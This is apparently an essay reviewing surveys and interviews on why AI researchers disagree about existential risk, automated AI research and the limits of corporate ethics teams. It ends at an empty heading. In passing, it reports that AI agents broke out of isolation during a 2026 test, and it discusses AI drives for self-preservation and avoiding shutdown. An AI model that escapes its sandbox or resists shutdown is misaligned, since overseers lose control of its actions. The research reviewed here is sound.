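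Some of those who objected to the first argument expected developers to solve alignment as part of their normal work, or thought testing would catch problems before release. Others said that designers would not choose such a dangerous objective, that perfect alignment was unnecessary, or that humans have alignment problems too. Against the second argument, people mostly said that designers would avoid creating such incentives or that humans and other AI systems would keep watch. Seventeen people called misuse a bigger problem than misalignment. This fits the later UCL survey, in which only about 3% named existential risk as their main worry.

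These objections are mostly about engineering, and many of the people who raised them understood what Gates was asking. But the objections often relied on someone else doing the testing or monitoring, much like the view that risk is another person's job.

### Did hearing the arguments matter?

About 76% of participants had heard of AI safety and 41% of AI alignment. In *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, Gates concludes that people who had heard of either were "weakly but fairly robustly" more likely to sympathise with the arguments. The difference was small for alignment. Just over half of those who had never heard of it (30 people) accepted the first argument, compared with a little over 60% of those who had (25 people).

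A person's expectations about AGI mattered more. Gates describes the belief that AGI will happen as approximately a prerequisite for concern, although many who believed it were unconcerned. Researchers who accepted both arguments also tended to work at higher-ranked universities and have more influence on their field, as measured by citations. This is evidence against the idea that only weak researchers worry, but it doesn't show that the worried are right. Academics and industry researchers did not differ much.

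Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the participants, and 82 replied. Forty-two (51%) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had led them to take some new action at work. These are high figures for a single conversation, but participants were not asked which way their beliefs had changed. People who had accepted the alignment argument were less likely to report a lasting effect (45%) than the others (roughly 60%). A sceptic who reported an effect might have become more worried or might have found better objections.

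Almost none of the 12 people who reported new actions had heard of alignment before the interview. Thirteen people had sounded interested in doing alignment research, but none of those who replied reported doing anything new. Enthusiasm in an interview was therefore a poor predictor of what people did, at least over half a year.

Gates hoped to interest researchers in alignment, and participants who had spent an hour with someone who clearly cared about the subject may have wanted to be polite. One person did most of the transcript labelling, and Gates checked only part of it. Gates also tended not to ask people who rejected the arguments whether they would work on alignment, to avoid frustrating them. The percentages are therefore rough, but the objections are a useful record of what a fairly ordinary group of researchers thought.

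The interviews took place about nine months before the release of ChatGPT, when Gates's example of an impressive system was GPT-3, which could write some text, translate and produce a little code. People who could not see a path to general AI were judging by systems like that one, whereas today's systems use tools and carry out long tasks as agents. The objection that testing will catch dangerous behaviour has also become easier to examine, because in July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, even though they were supposed to be isolated. A defender of testing could reply that people did discover the break-in. Even so, nobody should quote the 2022 figures as the field's present opinion.

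### The tool and the agent

Severin Field built the survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* from Gates's transcripts. Field used the AI model Claude to extract objections from 42 of the interviews, then turned the nine most common into statements for people to agree or disagree with. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Field emailed it to 1,090 people, mostly authors of NeurIPS papers, and 111 responded. Two-thirds were academics and only about 9% were safety researchers, most of them from a Cambridge fellowship that also funded the study.

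Respondents who thought future AI systems would be tools without goals of their own were more likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Field calls this the "controllable tool" view. On the "uncontrollable agent" view, advanced systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Respondents closer to the tool view wanted AGI sooner.

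The two views overlap. About 78% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These figures add up to about 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both. A researcher could consistently do so by thinking, for example, that the probability of disaster is 1%, that people who say 50% are exaggerating, and that 1% is plenty to worry about. The clusters describe which statements tend to go together, and many individuals fall between them.

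Field also asked how well people knew certain terms, including instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with unrelated goals might seek the same means, such as staying switched on. The paper's abstract says that only 21% of respondents had heard of the idea, but the detailed results show that 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. About 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name.

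Respondents who knew the safety terms were less sceptical. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. People who knew more about instrumental convergence also tended to be less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), and familiarity with the term accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

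One difficulty is that people can know an idea without knowing the term for it. Only a fifth of respondents knew instrumental convergence even fairly well, yet 51% agreed that advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control. Many had apparently reached a similar conclusion without the vocabulary, just as 30 of Gates's participants accepted the alignment argument without having heard of alignment. The most concerned respondents were also slightly less familiar with some concepts in ordinary machine learning, so a sceptic could use the same reasoning to claim that worry comes from not understanding how the systems work.

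Field also tested whether reading about the risks changes people's views. Each respondent read one of four short passages, assigned at random: the computer scientist Stuart Russell on alignment, a dramatic near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, or a news article that did not mention extinction. Respondents became slightly more concerned after reading, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. One objected that there was "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." Only 87 people, about 22 per passage, reached the questions after the reading, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Still, the result makes it unlikely that spending five minutes on a good article would persuade many sceptics.

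The choice of article may also matter. In *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?*, machine learning researchers rated several readings on how much they liked them, how much they agreed with them and how informative they found them. Their favourite was a set of posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, and they tended not to like pieces by Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith. Field, citing Gates, says that such researchers prefer technical writing by their own colleagues to more philosophical writing. A sceptic might therefore have seen the arguments only in a form that researchers find unconvincing, which is a milder version of the first explanation.

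### Three pioneers who know the arguments

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on deep learning, the method behind modern AI. All three know the technology well and have discussed the danger in public for years. In *Risk and responsibility at the frontier of AI*, Bojić (2025) used thematic analysis to compare two long public interviews with each man, one recent and one at least a year older.

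Hinton talked about existential and long-term risks in 28 passages and repeatedly put the chance of human extinction at 10 to 20%. Bengio raised extinction or the replacement of our species ten times. LeCun's interviews contained only five passages on the subject, and he did not accept the risk of extinction in any of them. He agreed that machines would eventually be smarter than people, but argued that an AI would try to dominate only if it had "hard-wired drives", and that engineers could leave these out.

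LeCun's reply addresses instrumental convergence directly, so he has encountered the idea. He thinks engineers will choose the system's goals and can include limits. The three men disagree about how far designers control what they build, and more reading would not settle that disagreement.

The comparison is limited because Bojić coded the interviews alone, starting from categories taken from earlier writing on AI risk, and because the number of passages depends partly on what the interviewers asked. Three famous men also can't represent a profession, but their disagreement shows that expertise does not guarantee agreement.

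Some of them also changed their views. Bengio described moving from excitement to worry. In 2024 he estimated that dangerous systems might arrive in 5 to 20 years, and in 2025 he shortened that to 2 to 10 years. He already knew the field thoroughly, so he probably changed his mind more because AI systems had become more capable than because he had learned more about the subject. LeCun saw the same progress, but his views barely changed.

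### Where the arguments part

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for exactly where such people disagree. They used language models to extract the reasoning about AI from hundreds of Lex Fridman podcast interviews recorded between 2018 and 2026. The models identified 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk, and compared every optimistic one with every pessimistic one by a different speaker. In 82% of the pairs, the two conclusions could not both be true. The researchers then used the models to identify root disagreements, those that would remain if the speakers settled everything else.

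The table shows how often the speakers used each kind of premise and how often it was the root of a disagreement. The examples come from comparing LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can permanently control a superintelligence.

| Kind of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements | LeCun and Yampolskiy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% | Could many good AI systems make a failure recoverable? |
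| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% | Will AI improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up? |
| Fact | 38.6% | 19.0% | Does the history of countermeasures apply where there is no second chance? |
| Value | 16.6% | 11.1% | None, since both consider extinction unacceptable |

Differences in definitions account for the small remainder of the disagreement. Koçak and colleagues summarise the dispute as "emergence versus design". Pessimists expect abilities and goals that nobody planned, whereas optimists expect engineers to build systems step by step and leave out dangerous drives. This split is close to Field's two clusters. Koçak's analysis and Bojić's both use LeCun's 2024 conversation with Fridman, so they are not fully independent evidence about him.

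The method depends heavily on how the models interpret the speakers. Three-quarters of the conclusions rested on at least one premise that the models supplied because the speaker never stated it. Two human reviewers checked 200 chains of reasoning and had no reservations about 196 of them, which is reassuring about the extraction but less so about the later comparisons. Fridman's guests include executives and investors as well as scientists, and the arguments people give on a podcast may not be the reasons for their beliefs.

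If the result holds, the "different outlooks" include disagreements about factual questions, such as whether AI will develop gradually or whether engineers can choose its goals. Events could settle these disagreements, whereas a conflict of values might survive any amount of evidence. The two sides may be hard to persuade because the decisive evidence has not arrived, even if each has heard all of the other's arguments.

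### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the closest thing to a proper test of whether more discussion helps. An adversarial collaboration brings together people who disagree to find out why. In April and May 2023 the institute recruited 11 experts who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and the other two were experts.

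The participants spent eight weeks reading, making forecasts and arguing online and in video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Over the project, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, while the concerned participants' fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said that any changes they made did not come from the project's arguments.

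The institute reports that each group could summarise the other's arguments well. But a commenter pointed out that the sceptics' summary omitted the concerned group's opening claim, that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely. Even after 80 hours, the sceptics may have missed the point their opponents considered most important.

Much of the difference came from people's starting assumptions. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, so they thought a sudden extinction improbable. Concerned participants started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often been fatal for less intelligent ones. They also trusted multi-step theoretical arguments, which the sceptics thought a poor way to predict the future. The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer, with the concerned group giving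 a 40% chance to a cluster of very bad outcomes from AI and the sceptics 30%. The concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450.

The organisers also looked for questions that could be answered by 2030 and whose answers would bring the groups closer together. The answer to one of the best would probably close only about 5% of the gap. Another strong question was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Sceptics said that real demonstrations would persuade them more than theory. The agents' break-in at Hugging Face is probably closer to such a demonstration than anything available in 2023, although those agents were not copying themselves or resisting shutdown.

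This is good evidence that well-informed people can argue in good faith for weeks and barely converge. But the organisers chose participants because they already disagreed strongly. A doctoral student who has never thought about the question might be far easier to persuade, and Gates's interviews suggest that some newcomers were.

### Why familiarity and worry go together

Both Gates and Field found that people who knew more about AI safety were somewhat more concerned. There are three ways to read this.

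The obvious explanation is that learning about alignment persuades people. More than half of Gates's newcomers accepted the alignment argument as soon as they heard it, which fits, but accepting one step in an argument is easier than coming to fear a catastrophe. Field's reading experiment is the better test because respondents did not choose what to read, and it found no clear effect. The adversarial collaboration also found very little effect.

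Concern could also lead people to learn about the risks. Someone who expects AGI in twenty years has more reason to find out what might go wrong than someone who expects it in two centuries. Gates's finding that concern seldom occurs without an expectation of AGI fits this reading. If so, sceptics lack familiarity because they are sceptical, and teaching them the vocabulary would leave most of them sceptical.

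Finally, a community may teach both knowledge and outlook. People who join an AI safety reading group or fellowship learn the terms and spend time with others who take the danger seriously. AI safety grew from a small circle, so someone who learned the field's vocabulary would have learned much of it from people who were already worried. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* describes how Open Philanthropy, which later funded the adversarial collaboration, made the subject a priority after informal talks with people who had already raised the alarm. Holden Karnofsky, who led the funder, wrote that he knew of nobody who had clearly thought more about the issues than the philosopher Nick Bostrom or staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

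An invented example shows how much a small group could affect the results of Field's survey. Suppose 100 people respond. Ten are safety researchers who all know the term "instrumental convergence" and all deny that catastrophic risks are overstated. Of the other 90, ten know the term. Half of those ten think the risks are overstated, as do half of the 80 who don't know the term, so knowing it makes no difference outside the safety group. Yet in the whole sample, only 5 of the 20 people who know the term call the risks overstated (25%), compared with 40 of the 80 who don't (50%). A reader who saw only these totals might conclude that learning the term had halved people's scepticism.

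The collaboration gives some direct support to the social reading. For both groups, one of the most informative things to know about the future was whether their own peers would change their minds. The finding could reflect simple conformity, or a sensible judgment that a trusted colleague who changes position may have noticed something important.

These readings can all be partly true, perhaps for different people. A newcomer may learn something, become worried, seek out others who share the worry, and after a few years have a settled view that no single article would shift. A sceptic's view can become settled in the same way among other sceptics.

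An experiment could separate the effects of knowledge and outlook better than another survey. Researchers could randomly assign several hundred doctoral students in machine learning to three groups: one would read the main arguments alone, one would read them and meet regularly with safety researchers, and one would do neither. If reading alone increased concern a year later, learning the arguments would explain much of the concern. If only the group with meetings became more concerned, contact with safety researchers would matter more than the arguments. If neither changed anything, the worried people in today's surveys were probably worried, or ready to be, before they learned the terms.

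## Laboratory and university researchers on AI that automates AI research

Reading arguments about AI risk seems to change few minds, but lab researchers also work on the most capable models every day. Whether that experience improves their judgement matters most for automated AI research, the use of AI to do the work of the people who build it. An AI system that could design a better successor might start a cycle in which each generation produces a better one more quickly, until people could no longer follow the progress. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion, an idea the mathematician I. J. Good proposed in the 1960s.

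Many practitioners consider automated AI research one of the most serious dangers of AI. Some of them are trying to achieve it, for the reasons lab staff usually give for building AI despite its risks. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has named automating scientific discovery as one of the company's main priorities, and the company plans to build automated researchers that would improve AI further.

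### What researchers expected in 2024

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked each researcher to imagine that their company had replaced every employee with 30 digital copies, as skilled as the original but thinking 30 times as fast. The company would then have 900 times as much mental labour, while its computing power for experiments kept growing at the recent rate. The interviewers asked how long one of the researcher's own projects would take in that world, and how long the company would need for progress that would normally take years or decades. The table gives one answer from each researcher.

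| Researcher | Time at the normal pace | Time with automated staff | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 4 or 5 years | 2 to 2.5 times |
| 2 | 5 years | 18 months | About 3 times |
| 3 | 60 years | 3 years | 20 times |
| 4 | 10 years | 3 or 4 years | About 3 times |
| 5 | 10 years | 1 or 2 years | 5 to 10 times |

These gains are far below 900-fold, mainly because most of the researchers thought experiments would still take time to run. In a hypothetical 100-day project, people spend 75 days thinking and writing code and 25 days waiting for computers. If the 75 days shrink 900-fold, to about two hours, the project still takes about 25 days, so it goes only four times faster.

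The digital staff might shorten the wait by working out which experiments they could run on smaller models. One researcher thought this would make the experiments 5% faster, and another ten times faster. The researchers also disagreed about whether the gains would last. Researcher 4 expected three years' worth of progress to come ten times faster but ten years' worth only about three times faster, whereas Researchers 1 and 5 expected the speed-up to grow over longer periods, as an intelligence explosion would require.

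One of the five was glad that others expected computing power to hold progress back, because "the vision of a software-only singularity just sounds terrifying." The interviewers found all five through their own professional networks, and thought the answers best represented researchers who already expected fast progress.

*Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), from Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, reports interviews with eight researchers from companies, non-profits and universities about their work. Participants considered ideas and planning vital, but their descriptions suggested that even senior people spent little time on these and a lot on writing code and finding errors. All eight expected automated engineering to drive any acceleration of AI R&D over the next five years, and they disagreed mainly about when it would arrive.

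Two participants expected that within five years researchers would describe an experiment in ordinary language and an AI agent would carry it out. Two others expected only a modest effect, and one participant called a productivity gain of 20 to 50% an extremely optimistic limit. The remaining four expected something in between.

Owen also showed participants tasks from tests then in development. In one, an AI system had to replace a component of an existing model with a more efficient version, retrain the model and measure the result. In another, it had to fix an error in code for graphics chips. Six of the eight thought that a system able to do such tasks alone would automate a substantial part of their work, but six also doubted that AI would be able to do them soon.

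### Twenty-five interviews in 2025

Field and colleagues asked more about danger in their 25 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each, held in August and September 2025. They asked how participants expected AI to speed up AI research and whether an intelligence explosion would follow. They then asked what companies would do with such systems, whether participants' colleagues talked about them, what risks they might bring and what might reduce those risks.

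Seventeen participants described a similar path, in which AI tools would first speed up individual researchers, then take over parts of a project while people decided its direction, and finally run the whole research cycle alone. Fifteen distinguished coming up with good ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, since a model can easily produce many of both.

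Participant 1, a lab researcher, had a rough timetable based on METR's measure of the length of tasks, in human working hours, that AI systems can complete about half the time. Participant 1 assumed that this length doubles every four months and that about five more doublings would bring it to 40 hours, a normal working week. Five doublings would take 20 months, so AI systems would reach that length in the spring of 2027.

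Twenty of the 25 participants named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that it would amplify the other risks. For example, if AI would otherwise be able to help someone design a pathogen in ten years, faster research might make that possible sooner and leave governments less time to prepare. Six participants worried about jobs or human relevance. Participant 12, a professor in China, applied this to AI researchers ("You become irrelevant"). Only two participants clearly rejected the idea that AI could keep improving itself.

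The figure of 20 out of 25 is weak evidence about the wider field, because recruitment favoured people interested in the subject. The literature searches used terms such as "intelligence explosion", and some contacts came through MATS, a programme for people entering AI safety research, which also funded the study.

### Secret models, red lines and transparency

According to the paper's abstract, 17 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the strongest systems for their own use. In the detailed results, only ten of the 20 people who clearly addressed the question expected labs to keep such models internal. Four expected public release, and six said it depended on factors such as a company's culture or government action. The abstract's count of 17 may include people who expected labs to sell weakened versions and keep the best for themselves.

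Twelve participants said releasing a model would help competitors. Ten pointed out that computers serving customers can't also run the company's experiments. Participant 10, who used to work at a lab, thought $100,000 of computing might do research worth $1 million in salaries. If so, selling the computing would make sense only if customers paid ten times its cost. On the other side, ten participants said labs need revenue to satisfy their investors, and seven thought governments might intervene. Participant 4, a lab researcher, predicted that "the FBI would raid them."

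Secrecy would make the danger harder to regulate because outsiders could not see how fast the research was going. Field and colleagues asked about red lines, which are limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments if an AI system crosses them. Scientists meeting in Beijing had already proposed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

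Participants disagreed about whether red lines were a good idea, and even supporters saw difficulties. A precise limit, such as a test score, may not match the danger it stands for, while a broad one, such as "autonomous self-improvement", is hard to measure. Participant 5, at a lab, thought verification would be "a nightmare". Governments could block useful work if they set a limit too early, and a limit set too late would do nothing. Participant 8, a former lab researcher, still saw a point in crude rules, calling red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

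The abstract also says that almost all participants favoured transparency measures, such as compulsory reports on how far a company had automated its research and more outside visibility into the models it uses internally. In the detailed results, five people clearly preferred transparency to red lines, often without being asked directly. The two statements don't conflict, since someone can favour both transparency and red lines, but the results give no count for "almost all". Transparency measures also postpone the hardest decision, which is what to do when a report is alarming.

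### How far automation had gone by late 2026

Some of these predictions have already come true. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that people can give Claude an underspecified engineering problem and leave it to find the method, and that Claude matches or outperforms skilled humans at carrying out a well-specified experiment. This is close to what Owen's two optimists expected by 2029. However, Anthropic also found large gaps in Claude's judgement when it had to choose goals, in both engineering and research. Field's participants who expected ideas to be harder to automate than execution were right about the order of progress.

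AI is also changing work outside research. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August 2026 interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Output rose as individual employees adopted new AI tools. Junior technical staff made up a smaller share of the company's hires, and hiring managers put more weight on judgement and autonomy.

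Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions came from agents waiting for a person.

In 2024, the five researchers expected computing power to be the main limit, but they were imagining a company whose digital staff needed no supervision. While people still set goals and check results, their attention runs out before computing power does. Participant 12 predicted in 2025 that "the human will become the bottleneck" and that companies would then do everything they could to remove people from the process. That pressure is easy to understand given Anthropic's figures, because if most delays come from waiting for a person, the quickest way to speed up the work is to ask people less often,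 including for safety checks.

### Where the labs and universities differed

In 2025, lab researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement. Academics were more divided, and several thought automation would take conceptual breakthroughs. Participants at non-profits and other companies mostly saw major obstacles, and the four former lab researchers had mixed views. Both main groups had exceptions. Participant 13, a professor, saw no obstacle to automating the work of a doctoral student. Participant 6, at a lab, expected gradual and visible change and objected to the idea that somebody would suddenly get self-improvement working.

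Every lab participant reported regular discussions about self-improving AI, which managers encouraged, while academics had often given the subject little thought. Participant 18, a doctoral student, said that anyone who raised it at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Participant 13 described scepticism as part of academic culture, where people who don't criticise seem not to know enough. This scepticism comes partly from the decades AI researchers have spent watching the field fall short of its promises.

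### Better evidence or a stake in the forecast

The case for trusting lab researchers is that they have seen more. They work with models before the public can use them, as when OpenAI spent six months on safety work and testing before releasing GPT-4. Participant 10 gave less weight to early access than to having watched several generations of models improve while the sceptics' arguments turned out to be false. Anthropic (2026) makes a related case for its own research institute, arguing that research on AI's effects on security, the economy and society needs close contact with frontier systems, just as safety research does. The company benefits if people accept this, but the argument could still be right. Within about a year of Field's interviews, steady improvement had let AI do much of its makers' work, as most of the lab researchers had expected.

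Selective memory weakens Participant 10's argument. Someone at a lab will probably remember the sceptics who were wrong better than the colleagues whose predictions failed. Outsiders can't easily correct the record because much of the evidence is confidential.

The case against trusting lab researchers is that they would have reasons to believe in rapid progress even if it were not coming. Their shares gain value when investors believe in it, and their colleagues and managers talk about it constantly. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a company that began with the fear that AI could end humanity and is now worth $1 trillion on the stock market. Some of Field's more sceptical participants thought labs had an incentive to exaggerate what their systems could do. Lab participants mentioned that "deep believers" often leave universities to join the labs. If so, the labs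 may attract people who already expect rapid progress more than they persuade their staff to expect it.

Financial interest explains forecasts of rapid progress better than it explains fear. An employee who cared only about the share price would probably predict powerful AI and play down the danger. But at least six of the 11 current or former lab researchers ranked automated research among the worst risks, since only five of all the participants did not. Their warnings could still serve as advertising, because they imply that the technology is powerful.

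University researchers have interests of their own. Reviewers reward criticism, and academics with a reputation for strange ideas can lose jobs or grants. A professor with little computing power may also prefer to think that progress still depends on insight, which universities can supply, rather than on scale.

Comparing people who do similar work in different places can help separate the effect of working closely on AI from the effect of local culture. Participant 12 said that Chinese AI companies were interested in applications and profit, and that people on the Chinese social network Weibo thought an intelligence explosion was impossible or years away. If developers at those companies agree, building large models is not enough to make someone expect an explosion, and Silicon Valley's culture probably contributes. But this is only one professor's impression, and it mixes company staff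 with social media users.

The former lab researchers are another useful comparison, because they have seen frontier work but depend less on a lab's success. Their mixed views might mean that belief weakens after people leave a lab. But there were only four of them, and they may have left partly because they disagreed with their colleagues.

### The certainty trough

In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a study of how engineers developed guidance systems for nuclear missiles, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie suggested that the people who produce knowledge about a technology are fairly uncertain about it, because they know how much judgement goes into their results. People who are committed to the technology but rely on others' results are the most confident. People who are hostile to it, or committed to a rival technology, are very uncertain. Uncertainty is lowest at a middle distance from the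 work, and MacKenzie called this dip the certainty trough.

Frontier researchers may still fit this pattern, even though they were the group most inclined to see a clear path. Field and colleagues classified people by whether they saw one, not by how sure they were. An academic can be certain that there are major obstacles, and a lab researcher who sees a clear path may have no idea how long it will take.

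When interviewers for Forethought asked for numbers, the insiders looked much more like MacKenzie's producers, stressing how uncertain they were. Researcher 3 thought an eight-month project would probably take three or four weeks in the imagined company, but might take only two to seven days. Lab researchers may therefore be confident about the direction of progress but unsure of its speed.

It is also hard to say who counts as a producer. Missile engineers had tested guidance systems and knew their faults, but nobody can know a fully automated AI laboratory that way because nobody has built one yet. Researchers who train models to write code also learn most of what they know about the rest of the system from colleagues. Inside a lab, the people most like MacKenzie's confident middle group may be sales and recruitment staff, who are committed to the technology but take the scientists' word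 for how it works.

### Anthropic's staff and the public

Anthropic has surveyed staff in every department. In August 2026, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues asked 1,334 employees and 10,980 US adults mostly the same questions for *The AI expectations gap* (2026).

| Question | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Think that by 2030 AI could handle four-fifths or more of the job they have now | 5% of workers | Over half |
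| Say that AI cuts a task to a quarter of the time or less | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |
| Economic growth in 2030 that the median person's answers imply | 5.4% | 17.1% |

The last row comes from entering each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model. The respondents did not forecast growth themselves, and the staff answers are not the company's official forecast.

The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. This counts against the idea that laboratory staff expect more because they have seen secret models. If that were the reason, they should also have rated present systems more highly, unless they were thinking only of public models. Sacher and colleagues think the groups differ in their experience of AI rather than in their theory of how it affects jobs. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment,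 and the link was about equally strong.

Experience probably explains part of the gap. Someone who has watched a day's work shrink to two hours has reason to expect further gains. But Anthropic's employees also have excellent access to the tools and an employer that has reorganised its work around them, and many of them write software, which AI does well. Even if they are right about their own jobs, they may misjudge how quickly AI will change a hospital or a building site. We also can't tell from the survey how many joined the company because they already expected rapid progress.

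It is also not a good test of the certainty trough. Between 12% and 21% of the public answered "don't know", depending on the question, and the researchers left those answers out. Staff could skip a question but could not answer "don't know", so an unsure employee may have guessed. Comparing the confidence of Anthropic's scientists with that of its sales staff would be a better test, if the questions let people express doubt.

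The public's expectations may also be rising. When the polling company repeated the survey with 7,613 US adults in September, the share expecting AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%. Respondents came from an online panel that people choose to join, so the change might partly reflect who answered.

None of these questions were about how dangerous AI is. Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center discussed that subject in an interview with Robert Wiblin, drawing on several large surveys of US adults and AI experts. The public was increasingly apprehensive, partly because it feared that AI could not be controlled, while the experts were much more optimistic. Pew's experts were not necessarily lab staff, but the contrast shows that people who know less about AI, and may expect less from it, don't always fear it less.

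## What limits safety and ethics teams inside companies

Several lab researchers in Field and colleagues' study considered automated AI research one of the worst risks, yet their industry is pursuing it. Employees may care less about such risks than they say, or they may share the engineering mindset that Nathan and Hyams described and leave governance to others. They may also care a great deal but have no means of changing their company's products.

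Ethics workers are a useful group to study because they took jobs finding and reducing harm. If they often fail to change products, indifference can't be the main reason. Social scientists have also interviewed many more ethics workers than safety researchers at frontier labs.

Unease is common among other developers too. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports that more than half of the 421 software developers in a 2024 survey had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. Researchers at the University of Oslo and the Peace Research Institute Oslo conducted the survey.

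### Three interview studies

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) is based on 25 interviews, 21 of them with people who worked on responsible AI. Their companies had between about 6,000 and several hundred thousand employees. The team also observed about 40 hours of public talks, conferences and webinars in 2022, but did not watch anyone at work inside a company.

For an earlier study, *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people in 19 organisations in late 2019. Fourteen of them worked on responsible AI by themselves rather than in a team. Eleven did the work in their own time, on top of their official jobs.

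The third study, *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023), is about software engineers in general. It draws on 115 survey responses from the summer of 2022 and interviews with 21 of the respondents. The questions covered any ethical concern, so the answers range from spam to military drones. Only one interviewee worked for a large technology company at the time. Everyone had volunteered to talk about an ethical concern, so the study can't show how common such concerns are, but it does show what happens to them in ordinary firms.

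### Launch dates and measures of success

Most of the ethics workers Ali and colleagues interviewed found product teams friendly, but they usually had too little time to do their work. Senior managers set launch dates, partly to beat investors' expectations, and product managers decided what work could be done before the launch. Teams often consulted ethics staff only after training a model.

Suppose a team has 12 weeks to launch a product and asks for an ethics review in week 10. The reviewer finds that the model works badly for one group of users because the training data include too few of them. Collecting more data would take three weeks, and retraining and testing another two, so the launch would slip to week 15. If the reviewer had noticed the gap in week 2, the team could have collected the data while it did other work, and might have launched on time. The same advice causes a much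 longer delay when the review comes late, and the reviewer then looks like the cause.

Companies also reward work whose results they can measure. Many set a "North Star" metric, such as revenue or monthly users, and judge teams and individuals by their contribution to it. A doctoral student whom Ali and colleagues call James interned at a company that depended on keeping users engaged. He studied whether slowing users down would make the product more responsible. To persuade managers, he had to show that leaving the product alone would lose the company more money than changing it. He never saw anyone produce evidence that strong.

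Ethics workers can have trouble showing that their warnings are worth following, even when the warnings make financial sense. Suppose a feature will earn $2 million in its first year and has a 5% chance of causing harm that costs the company $50 million. The expected cost is $2.5 million, so the company should not launch it even if it cares only about money. But 19 times out of 20 nothing goes wrong, and the manager who ignored the warning appears to have been right. If the company follows the warning instead, it never finds out whether the feature would have caused harm.

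Rakova's interviewees had similar trouble at performance reviews, where volunteers struggled to explain what their work had achieved. Some thought misleading metrics were a bigger threat than having none. Engineers wanted a number to aim for. When one of Ali's participants recommended tools that measure how fairly a model treats different groups, engineers asked him whether the pass mark was 80% or 85%, but often no such standard existed. Widder (2024), in *Epistemic Power, Objectivity and Gender in AI Ethics Labor*, argues that relying on quantified practices gives less weight to what people know from experience. A new fairness metric could therefore help an ethics team be heard while making it harder to raise anything the metric leaves out.

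### Depending on the people whose work you question

An ethics team usually can't fix a model itself. It needs access to the data, engineers who know the system, and money to collect or relabel examples, all of which the product team controls. Ethics workers therefore rely on persuasion. A participant called Ayesha described having to message engineers often enough to get help but not so often that she annoyed them. Another, Kate, rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and told teams she was there to help them make a better product.

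This works when the ethical problem is also a fault in the product. Widder and colleagues sort concerns by how much of the business they call into question: a bug, a feature, a whole product, or the company's reason for existing. When an engineer reported an error in software that simulated construction cranes, the company investigated thoroughly because recent accidents had made everyone nervous. A machine learning researcher worried about software that identifies strangers from their faces. He persuaded managers to build a tool that only checks whether two photographs show the same person, by arguing that the team was too small for the harder task. But an engineer at a payday lender saw no point in raising a concern, since the only remedy would have been to close the company.

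Some product teams never involve ethics staff. Ali's team interviewed a director, Siva, who said he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team and that ethical issues rarely surfaced because the company was well managed. Academics, however, had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that a company can employ ethics specialists without most of its product managers knowing.

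### No power to stop a launch

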